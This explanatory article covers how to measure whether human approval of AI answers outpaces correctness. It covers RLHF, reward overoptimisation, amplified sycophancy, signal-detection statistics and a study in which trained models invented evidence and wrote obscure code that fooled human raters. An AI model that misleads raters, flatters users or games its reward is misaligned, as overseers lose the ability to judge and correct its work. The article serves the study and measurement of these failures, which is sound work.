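# Measuring whether human approval of AI answers rises faster than their correctness

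## What does it mean for approval to rise faster than correctness?

Approval is whether a person judges an AI answer to be right, and correctness is whether it is right. When people approve of more answers from a new model, the answers may have improved, but the wrong ones may also have become harder to recognise. Counting approvals alone cannot show which has happened. Researchers can tell by using questions whose correct answers they already know. For each new model, they count how often people approve and how often the model is right, then check whether approval is rising faster than correctness.

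The problem matters more as crude mistakes become rarer. In May 2026 Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* quoted Dan Klein, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, calling AI systems "plausibility engines". According to the article, their makers optimise for speed, user satisfaction, helpfulness and task completion rather than truth.

### One wrong answer, two verdicts

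In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked a language model whether the Belphins, who govern the Earth in a science-fiction story, are robots or an alien race. The correct answer is robots. They asked the model before and after training it on a stand-in for human approval, and both times it chose the alien race and supported its choice with quotations from the story.

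Raters had three minutes to judge an answer, with the story open beside it. Passages in this question set average about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which take perhaps 15 minutes to read, so raters had to skim and rely on the answer's argument. One rater rejected the earlier version because the quoted lines did not rule out robots. Another approved the later version, writing that it "provides the evidence needed and thus the answer is correct," although the answer was still wrong.

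A single case doesn't show how often this happens, so we need rates. A *rater* is a person who judges whether an AI answer is right or acceptable, or which of two answers is better. The *approval rate* is the share of a model's answers that raters judge to be right. The *correctness rate* is the share that are right according to a *verified answer set*, which is a set of questions whose correct answers someone established independently of the raters and the models being tested. For the Belphins question, three to five people established the answer with no time limit.

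A *release* is a model version that a developer makes available under a fixed name and date. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a model from one point in its training. Developers save many checkpoints and release few of them. The two versions in the Belphins case were research checkpoints.

### How training on ratings works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people, or a model imitating them, rate highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard method, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

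1. A team of 40 contractors wrote sample answers, and OpenAI trained a text-completing model to imitate such answers on about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked alternative answers to about 33,000 prompts. From the rankings OpenAI trained a *reward model*, which predicts human ratings and takes the raters' place during training.
3. The language model answered a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that high-scoring answers became more likely. No person rated anything in this step.

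Developers can then collect new rankings on the improved model and repeat steps 2 and 3.

The reward model gives each answer a score, r. Training usually fits these scores so that a rater prefers answer a to answer b with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))). An answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time. The fit depends only on the difference between scores, so nothing in it ties them to truth. The scores are fitted to *preference votes*, in which a rater chooses the better of two answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warns that the chosen answer is often not correct. Sometimes both answers are wrong, and the vote is still used in training.

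RLHF is now only one of the methods used to train a model after its initial training. The November 2026 edition of Lambert's book places it between imitation of good answers and a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check of the answer supplies the reward. Current models are usually trained with all three.

### True correctness, human rating, reward score

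Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities: true correctness, human ratings, and the reward model's score. Developers want correct answers, but establishing correctness can take several experts without a time limit, so they usually collect cheaper ratings from individual people in a hurry. The reward model's score costs almost nothing per answer, so training is set up to increase it. Errors enter both when ratings stand in for correctness and when the score stands in for ratings.

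Mismatches between the reward score and the human rating are the easier kind of error to notice. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports an experiment in which OpenAI researchers optimised models increasingly strongly against a reward model and asked people to judge the resulting summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under heavier optimisation, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually human preferences were anti-correlated with its predictions. People could tell that these summaries were bad by reading them, even though the reward score was misleading.

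Errors in the human ratings themselves are worse, because nobody involved in the training sees them. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched video clips of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. The robot ended up holding its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp on video. A reward model that predicted those ratings perfectly would still have rewarded failure. The researchers fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth.

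The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives developers the usual advice not to trust a high reward score and to evaluate the finished system with held-out human judgments, among other checks. Those judgments would have caught the bad summaries but probably missed the problem with the robot hand, since new raters would have looked through the same camera.

### Goodhart's law

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) state the general principle, known as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." They measured the effect for reward models. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of humans and trained smaller models to imitate it. As optimisation against a smaller model continued, that model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then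 fell.

One of their two methods, best-of-n, does not train the language model. It draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. They fitted the gold score for this method as d(α − βd), where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones, and α and β are constants. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is lost at twice that distance.

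Collecting more ratings raises the achievable gain only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise it by only about 40%. In both studies, the gold standard represents what people prefer, so extra data brings the reward model closer to the raters' judgments, including their mistakes.

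Gao and colleagues also analyse the mildest form of the law, which applies directly to approval. Suppose a score equals true quality plus independent random noise. Selecting for a high score then favours both quality and noise, in proportion to how much each varies. If they vary equally, true quality rises half as fast as the score. True quality never falls in this model, so approval can rise faster than correctness while the answers are still improving.

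### Why no intention is needed

The mathematics describes this without assuming that the model is trying to fool people. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from a known result about idealised RLHF. The trained model produces each answer with its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of optimisation, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Training therefore reweights answers that the model could already give, and whatever raters reward becomes more common.

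Suppose a model answers a certain question correctly 50% of the time, gives a clumsy wrong answer 40% of the time, and gives a persuasive wrong answer 10% of the time. Raters cannot tell the persuasive answer from the right one, so both get a reward of 1 and the clumsy one gets 0. With β = 2, the right answer rises to 76%, the persuasive wrong answer rises to 15%, and the clumsy one falls to 8%. Approval therefore rises by 32 points, from 60% to 92%, while correctness rises by 26 points, from 50% to 76%.

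Suppose instead that a question is too hard for the model to ever answer correctly, but 20% of its wrong answers are persuasive. The same training raises approval from 20% to 65%, while correctness stays at zero. This is the Belphins pattern, and it requires only that some wrong answers please raters more than others.

Shapira and colleagues tested the mechanism on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with a user's stated belief even when it is false. For questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Because the researchers instructed the model to agree or to correct, this figure measures how often the reward models favoured agreement, not how often a chatbot is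 sycophantic. Best-of-n selection then made agreement more frequent on those questions and less frequent on the others. The more important result is therefore that optimisation amplifies a bias already in the reward rather than creating one.

Checking the reward model before optimisation may not reveal the problem. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. Two are common, each with a probability of 49%, and their true acceptability is 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2% and an acceptability of 0.4. The reward model ranks the two common answers correctly, so it looks sound on ordinary output. But a spurious feature gives the rare, worst answer the highest reward, so optimisation makes that answer more likely.

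How far reward and truth can separate depends on the reward. In an extreme case, the legal reasoning experiment in *Better Call Reward* (2026), the reward measured surface features of the text. It rose from −0.5 to +1.7 over about 15,000 scored answers, while the true reward stayed around zero. By contrast, people preferred the largest version of InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues also found it more truthful. On tasks where answers should stick to a given text, InstructGPT models invented information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. Training on human feedback can raise approval and correctness together, but whether it does so in a given model has to be measured.

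### Why measure across releases

Suppose raters approve of 70% of a release's answers, but only 60% of the answers are correct. This ten-point difference is the approval–correctness gap. It could come from lenient raters, a short time limit or an unusually tricky set of questions, any of which would produce a gap even for a model never trained on human ratings. But if those conditions stay the same for the next release, they cannot by themselves explain a change in the gap. If approval rises to 80% and correctness to 70%, the gap is still ten points, and raters approve of more answers because more are correct. If correctness rises only to 61%, the gap grows to 19 points, and nearly all of the extra approval needs another explanation.

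A single measurement also does not show whether true quality is still rising or has begun to fall, because in the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues observed, the same level of quality can occur on either side of the peak. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern, in which high reward accompanies real quality early in training but the link breaks down later, when the model produces answers unlike those on which the reward was reliable. Developers collect new ratings on each improved model and train again, so such a turn would appear across a series of releases.

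The dates of the models matter as well as their names. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic. Lambert recounts that it told a user who claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet" that this was incredibly powerful. The product was still called GPT-4o, so anyone comparing models by name alone would have treated two quite different models as one.

If the gap between approval and correctness widens across a series of releases, approval has risen faster than correctness on the questions tested. Releases differ in much more than their exposure to human ratings, so the comparison does not establish the cause, let alone anything about a model's aims.

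### Why questions with known answers

Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. Raters can vote, but there is no verified answer, so their approval can't be compared with a correctness rate. A question like who is president of the United States does have an answer that can be checked, and studies of the gap between approval and correctness use tasks of this kind: reading questions with an agreed answer, or programming problems where a solution must pass a set of tests.

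Most of what people ask chatbots has less clear-cut answers than the questions in these studies, so the results may not carry over. Wen and colleagues list testing only two kinds of task as a limitation, though they expect the same human weaknesses to affect judgments of other tasks. The gap between approval and correctness could be larger for business advice or policy analysis, where developers may have only ratings to train on. When answers are checkable, developers can train on correctness directly, which should keep the gap smaller. But the gap could also be smaller in everyday use, because researchers often choose questions that are hard to judge in a few minutes, while users can easily test the answers to many of their own requests. A gap on checkable questions is evidence that raters can be misled under those conditions, but it doesn't measure how often they are misled about everything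 else.

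## How is the gap calculated?

The approval–correctness gap is G = A − C, where A is the approval rate and C is the correctness rate. Finding out where a gap comes from requires two more rates. The *true approval rate*, T, is the share of right answers that raters judge to be right, and the *false approval rate*, F, is the share of wrong answers they judge to be right.

Every approved answer is either right or wrong. Right answers make up a share C of the total and raters approve of a share T of them, which contributes C·T to the approval rate. Wrong answers make up the remaining 1 − C, and raters approve of a share F of those. So

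A = C·T + (1 − C)·F

Subtracting C from both sides and rearranging gives

G = (1 − C)·F − C·(1 − T)

The gap equals the share of all answers that are wrong but approved minus the share that are right but rejected, so the two kinds of mistake can cancel out. If raters wrongly approve 10% of answers and wrongly reject another 10%, the gap is zero even though they misjudged 20% of the answers. Wen and colleagues also report the evaluation error rate, which is the sum of the two shares and so counts every answer that raters misjudge.

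Calculating A, T and F requires a yes-or-no verdict on each answer. Wen and colleagues asked raters how confident they were that an answer was correct (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%) and counted anything above 50% as approval. A stricter cut-off would have lowered all three figures for the same raters and answers, so researchers have to use the same cut-off for every release.

### A shrinking gap with more convincing errors

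Consider two invented releases.

| | Release 1 | Release 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness rate, C | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| True approval rate, T | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| False approval rate, F | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Wrong but approved, (1 − C)·F | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Right but rejected, C·(1 − T) | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Approval rate, A | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Gap, G | +0.10 | +0.04 |

From release 1 to release 2, the gap shrinks from ten points to four and the evaluation error rate falls from 30% to 20%. But F, the share of wrong answers that raters approve, rises from 40% to 60%. Release 2 gives so few wrong answers that this rise has little effect on either figure. Reports of G should therefore include F and T.

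The gap would have changed even if raters had judged as before. If T had stayed at 0.80 and F at 0.40, a rise in correctness to 0.80 would have brought approval to 0.72 and the gap to −0.08. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the general rule for language models that judge answers in place of people, and the same algebra applies to human raters. When T and F are constant, the gap is positive if C is below F/(F + 1 − T) and negative if C is above it. For a judge with a T of 0.9 and an F of 0.3, the gap changes sign at 75% correctness.

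Release 2's gap of +0.04 is thus 12 points higher than it would have been if judging had not changed. Eight of those points come from raters accepting a larger share of the right answers, and four from raters accepting a larger share of the wrong ones. Judging must also have changed if the gap stays level while correctness rises, because imperfect raters' approval always rises more slowly than correctness when T and F are constant. If approval and correctness both rise by ten points, for example, raters must be accepting a larger share of the right answers, the wrong ones, or both.

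Measuring T and F once is not enough to infer the correctness of later releases from approvals alone. Solving the first equation for C gives C = (A − F)/(T − F), which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Using release 1's T and F with release 2's approval rate gives (0.84 − 0.40)/(0.80 − 0.40) = 1.10, or 110% correct, which is impossible.

The failure also happens with real data, and the results can look reasonable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. But one of the AI judges, Mistral Large, could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (T − F was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen). The judge's raw verdicts put Gemma about 13 points behind, and correcting them with error rates shared between the two models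 put it 33 points behind. T and F depend on both the judge and the model, so researchers have to measure them again for each release.

F also depends on which questions a model gets wrong. The questions a later release still gets wrong may be harder to judge, so F could rise even if the model does not argue more persuasively.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Raters may approve more wrong answers because they have become worse at telling right from wrong, or because they have become more willing to approve any answer. Signal detection theory distinguishes these causes. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) summarises the theory as a model of an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Here the signal is a right answer, and the evidence is how right the answer looks to the rater. Right answers look more right on average, but the distributions for right and wrong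 answers overlap, so at any threshold the rater approves some wrong answers and rejects some right ones.

*Sensitivity*, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two distributions, in units of their spread. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A negative c means that raters lean towards approval. If both distributions are bell-shaped and equally wide, then

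d′ = z(T) − z(F)

c = −½·(z(T) + z(F))

where z converts a rate into standard deviations on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

For release 1, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.40) is −0.25, which gives a d′ of 1.09 and a c of −0.29. For release 2, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.60) is 0.25, which gives a d′ of 1.03 and a c of −0.77. Raters tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well as before but accept far more answers. If d′ had stayed at 1.09 and only the criterion had moved, F would have risen to 0.59, so the shift in criterion accounts for about 19 points of the 20-point rise in F. A release with a T of 0.72 and an F of 0.50 would have the same criterion as release 1, −0.29, but a d′ of only 0.58, because raters would have lost much of their ability to tell right from wrong.

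c can fall even if raters have not become more lenient, because it is measured from the midpoint between the right and the wrong answers. Suppose release 2 writes more fluently than release 1, so that both its right and its wrong answers look more correct. More of both then pass the same threshold, and c falls just as it would if raters had become more lenient. Greater acceptance can also be justified. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula in which the best threshold depends on the ratio of true statements to errors, so raters may have good reason to trust a model that is right more often.

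The calculation also fails when raters approve of every wrong answer or none of them, because z is then infinite. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the number of approvals and 1 to the number of answers, so 20 approvals out of 20 become 20.5/21, or 0.98.

### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

Some studies ask people how likely an answer is to be right and analyse the percentages directly. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, did this with 301 people in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions, which were mostly too specialised for the participants to answer themselves, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

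The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which they read from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. The participants never saw those probabilities. *Calibration error* measures how far confidence is from accuracy. To calculate it, the estimates are sorted into bins, and the absolute differences between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin are averaged, weighted by bin size. An error of zero means that confidence matches accuracy in every bin. The *calibration gap* is the calibration error for people minus the error for the model.

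For discrimination the researchers used the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The *discrimination gap* is the model's advantage over people on this measure. With the models' ordinary explanations, Steyvers and colleagues found:

| | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, people | AUC, model | AUC, people |
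|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling which answers were right. Under the equal-width model above, their AUC of 0.59 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.3, well below the 1.09 and 1.03 of the invented releases. On the multiple-choice questions, their calibration error came mainly from overconfidence. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were not clearly better than others at judging GPT-3.5's answers on it.

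A second experiment varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The barest version, at about nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Participants were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in the bare statements. But the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, and the researchers' statistical test favoured no real difference. The extra words raised confidence without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. In a study with yes-or-no verdicts, such an effect would raise both T and F and appear as a shift in criterion. A new release could therefore gain approval by writing longer answers, without being right more often.

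People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgments where this happened to be the case, such as those where "I am not sure" appeared on an answer the model gave a low probability, and the AUC for GPT-3.5 rose from 0.59 to 0.69. They had chosen the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence to make the result look good, but the average over all the cut-offs they tried was still 0.65.

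The calibration gap differs from G because calibration error counts overconfidence and underconfidence alike, whereas G's sign distinguishes them. The calibration gap also compares people with the model's confidence, so it would shrink if the model became worse calibrated and people stayed the same. The size of the errors depends on the questions too. The researchers picked questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, which lowered GPT-4o's accuracy to 63%, from 85% on the larger set they drew from. To calculate G from data like these, one would subtract the model's accuracy from people's average confidence, or use a fixed cut-off to turn each estimate into a verdict.

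### What preference votes can supply

Far more preference votes are available than verdicts on correctness. The best-known source is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how the site turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. The same formula links a reward model's scores to preference votes, but Arena estimates one strength for each model instead of a score for each answer.

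As with reward scores, only differences in strength matter, so analysts must fix the scale by convention. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) sets one model's strength to zero. *ArtifactArena* (2026) sets the average rating to 1,000 and uses a scale where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning a vote. On that scale, a model should win 64% of votes against one rated 100 points lower, whether their ratings are 1,500 and 1,400 or 1,100 and 1,000.

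Subtracting a correctness rate of 80% from an Arena rating of 1,400 is meaningless because the two numbers are on different scales. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* describes its score as "not a percentage of anything". A win rate is a percentage, but subtracting correctness from it doesn't work either, because a win rate depends on the opponent. A model matched against an identical copy of itself wins half the votes whether it is right 5% or 95% of the time. When Arena added factual accuracy to its rankings, it converted accuracy into contests between answers, won by the answer whose claims are more likely to be true. Arena then fits a single Bradley–Terry model to these results and the human votes.

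People's votes for an answer may not reflect whether they think it is true. In one experiment in *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024), 80 participants filled in 400 surveys, each offering a choice between a falsehood and an uninformative truth. They preferred the falsehood in 68% of cases. Those who had picked the falsehood were then asked whether specific sentences in it were true, and they answered correctly about 85% of the time, so most of them could apparently recognise the falsehood they preferred.

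Experts' votes also leave out much of what they think about accuracy. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), clinicians chose between two answers to a medical question and rated each answer from −2 to +2 on several criteria. In about 5,200 comparisons, only 2.1% of votes went to the answer the clinician had rated less accurate. But in 39% of votes, the clinician had rated the chosen answer no more accurate than the other, usually because the two were tied. A tie may mean that both answers were accurate or that both were dangerous, and the vote doesn't show which. The ratings are still opinions, so calculating F would also require verified answers.

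Votes become useful when researchers know that one answer in a pair is right and the other wrong, because they can then report how often the wrong answer wins. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) collected such data from crowd workers, who chose between a truthful answer and one that agreed with the user's mistaken belief. The workers cast five votes on each of 266 misconceptions and were not allowed to look anything up. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) reports the equivalent figure for AI judges on mathematics, chess and other hard questions. The wrong solution won between 8% and 22% of the time, depending on the subject and the model that wrote the solutions.

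This rate measures sensitivity but not the criterion. In the signal detection model, a right answer beats a wrong one from the same release with a probability equal to the AUC. The wrong answer would win 22% of such pairs for release 1 and 23% for release 2, so these votes would barely reflect the rise in F from 40% to 60%. Pairing each release's wrong answers with the same stored right answers would be better, because the wrong answers would then win more often if they had become more convincing in absolute terms.

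### How many wrong answers are enough?

F, the share of wrong answers that raters approve, becomes harder to measure as models improve because there are fewer wrong answers to sample. At 95% correctness, 1,000 questions yield 950 right answers and 50 wrong ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a rate p from n independent questions as √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. If raters approve half the wrong answers, the interval on F is about ±14 points, while the interval on T, the share of right answers they approve, is about ±2 points when T is 0.90. With 50 wrong answers from each of two releases, the interval on a rise in F from 0.40 to 0.60 is ±19 points, almost as large as the rise. Measuring F to within ±5 points takes about 385 wrong answers, which means 7,700 questions at 95% correctness and more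 than 38,000 at 99%.

A study can report a precise, stable gap and still provide almost no information about how convincing the wrong answers are. With C at 0.95, T at 0.90 and F at 0.50, G is −7 points, and 1,000 answers with one rating each give an interval of about ±2 points. But even if F rose from 0.30 to 0.70, G would change by only two points.

The formula is unreliable in small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that with 100 questions, 95% intervals of this type contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval. If raters approve of 2 wrong answers out of 50, the formula gives a range of −1% to 9%, while the Wilson interval is 1% to 13%.

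Collecting more ratings of the same 50 answers reduces the uncertainty only up to a point. Part of the uncertainty comes from which answers are in the sample, and part from which rater judges each answer. More ratings reduce only the second part. Miller analyses the same problem for models that answer each question several times. In his example, each question has its own success rate, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Applied to ratings, this means that the share of raters fooled by a wrong answer varies evenly from none to all. The interval on F then shrinks from ±14 points with one rating per answer to ±10 with four, and no number of raters can bring it below ±8.

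Treating repeated ratings as independent hides this limit. Five ratings on each of the 50 answers make 250 ratings, which would suggest an interval of ±6 points. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard correction, which divides the number of ratings by the design effect, 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of ratings per answer and ρ is the correlation between ratings of the same answer. In Miller's example ρ is one third, so the 250 ratings count as about 107 independent ones and the interval is ±9.5 points.

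When several questions concern one passage, as is common in reading tests, a rater or a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller found that allowing for this could triple the standard error. A lenient rater who judges hundreds of answers likewise affects all their scores. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that tracking each rater's habits across items increases the uncertainty. For one of its datasets, the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100.

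Adding wrong answers helps more than adding ratings, and it needn't take much of the raters' time. Where a computer can check answers against the verified set, researchers can score many thousands of them, send raters all the wrong ones and a sample of the right ones, and then calculate the approval rate from A = C·T + (1 − C)·F. Lee and colleagues show that an unequal split between right and wrong examples can narrow the interval for the same number of labels. However, raters who see wrong answers half the time may become more suspicious than people using a model that is right 95% of the time. Researchers should therefore keep the proportion of wrong answers the same for every release, so that any added suspicion affects all releases alike.

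## Does training for human approval make wrong answers more convincing?

The most direct test so far is the experiment behind the Belphins case. Wen and colleagues trained two small language models on stand-ins for human approval and paid people to judge answers from before and after the training. Raters approved many more of the wrong answers produced after the training. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, published the study in 2025. A critique published on the conference's blog track in 2026 does not dispute the raters' verdicts but attributes much of the effect to faults in the training.

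### Tasks, rewards and raters

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Wen and colleagues cut the four options to two, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The programming task used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems. A Python program counted as correct only if it passed all of the dataset's tests for the problem, about 34 on average.

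The reading model was Llama 2 and the programming model was DeepSeek-Coder, each with 7 billion parameters. The researchers first trained both to imitate sample answers and used the resulting models as baselines. They then trained the reading model in two separate runs, each with its own reward model. One was a task-specific reward model trained on about 8,500 human judgments of arguments about QuALITY questions. The other was a general reward model trained on about 38,700 preference votes from Chatbot Arena.

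The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for them. In a pilot, raters typically checked a program by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as one rater's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63). Correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

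Thirty-five native English speakers from the freelance site Upwork judged the reading answers. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students. Ten engineering and computer science students with Python experience judged the programs. The researchers had dropped ten other people from each group after a practice round, for faults such as agreeing blindly with the model. Raters had three minutes for each reading answer and ten for each program, which they could run on their own tests. They did not know which version of the model they were judging.

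Raters on the reading task earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. On the programming task, a verdict given with full confidence earned $9 if correct and $1 if wrong, while "unsure" earned $2. This scheme was meant to discourage raters from answering "unsure", but it also rewarded false certainty, since a rater with no idea would earn $5 on average by claiming full confidence. The confidence figures for programs are therefore a poor measure of how sure raters were, but raters still earned the most by choosing the verdict they thought more likely to be right.

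### Approval before and after training

| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluation error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False approval rate, F | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, so almost all of the extra approval widened the gap between approval and correctness. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, raters misjudged 58.5% of its answers on the reading task, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

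The changes in approval and in the evaluation error rate together show which mistakes became more common. If correctness had stayed exactly level, the share of programs that were wrong but approved would have risen by about 14 points, and the share that were right but rejected would not have risen. In reading with the task-specific reward, the share of wrong but approved answers would have risen by about 11 points and the share of right but rejected ones by about 5, so those raters became worse at recognising right answers as well as wrong ones.

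Wen and colleagues calculated F only on *matched errors*, wrong answers to questions that both versions got wrong. A shift towards harder questions therefore can't explain the rise. In the reading task, each question had only one wrong option, so both versions had also picked the same wrong answer, and only their arguments for it differed.

Each setting had roughly 100 matched errors. With one rating per answer, the 95% interval on each rise in F is about ±13 points. All three intervals exclude zero, but the sizes of the rises are uncertain. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, made more errors on the trained model's answers, so a few gullible raters do not account for the rises. Raters also did not put less effort into checking the trained model's answers. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes for answers from both versions of the model. On the programming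 task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

### What persuaded the raters

The raters also explained their verdicts in writing. On reading questions, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the earlier version's was often irrelevant or nonsensical. One question was about the effects of redirecting money to open-access journals. The earlier version argued loosely for the wrong option, citing publishers' savings. The trained version supported the same option with named studies and sums in billions of dollars, and a rater agreed that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

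Greater consistency also made the trained version's wrong answers more convincing. The earlier version sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which raters noticed at once. The trained version usually defended the same option throughout, and its errors about cause and effect were harder to spot.

The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow than the earlier version. Its programs also contained fewer of the errors that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one case, a rater read the earlier version's clearly structured program and saw that it missed a condition. The trained model's program passed only 33% of the dataset's tests, compared with 58% for the earlier one, but the rater could not follow the code and wrote three tests instead. The program passed all three, and the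 rater approved it.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method detected bad code almost perfectly (AUC 0.99) when the code came from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on the new model's programs.

### Training on correctness instead

As a control, the researchers trained the same models with true correctness as the reward and had raters judge answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. F rose much less than under the approval-based rewards. The reading model was not rewarded for better arguments, and raters often answered "unsure". On programs, raters became more confident and their confidence matched the truth better. Reinforcement learning does not by itself make wrong answers as convincing as the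 approval-based rewards did.

Rater error can rise even when training doesn't reward persuasion, because rewarding only correctness can make answers harder to understand. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained an OpenAI model to solve grade-school mathematics problems, rewarding only correct final answers. Its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, although the answers were right. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them. But confused raters may reject right answers instead of approving wrong ones, which would lower T without raising F.

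The same study also rewarded a model for wrong solutions that a much smaller AI verifier accepted. Over successive rounds, the model's mistakes became subtler and human contractors caught fewer of them, even though the training used no human judgments. A weakness that a model learns to exploit in an AI judge can thus carry over to people. But Kirchner and colleagues warn that design flaws may have affected this set of ratings. They also deliberately rewarded convincing errors, whereas Wen and colleagues did not.

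### The missing passages

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examine whether Wen and colleagues had nevertheless built a push towards persuasion into their experiment. They had planned to build on the experiment and found problems in its code. During training, the code cut each reading passage to about 480 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. When they asked GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, it judged that they contained too little information to settle 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions.

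The reward model received the question, the options and the argument, but not the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check a quotation against the passage. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time. Such a model is right on about half of two-option questions whatever it argues, and only its arguments can improve. This is similar to the earlier invented example of a question too hard for the model.

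The critics then gave both models the full passages. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in longer texts. They had the model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In the original setup, accuracy had stayed near 50%.

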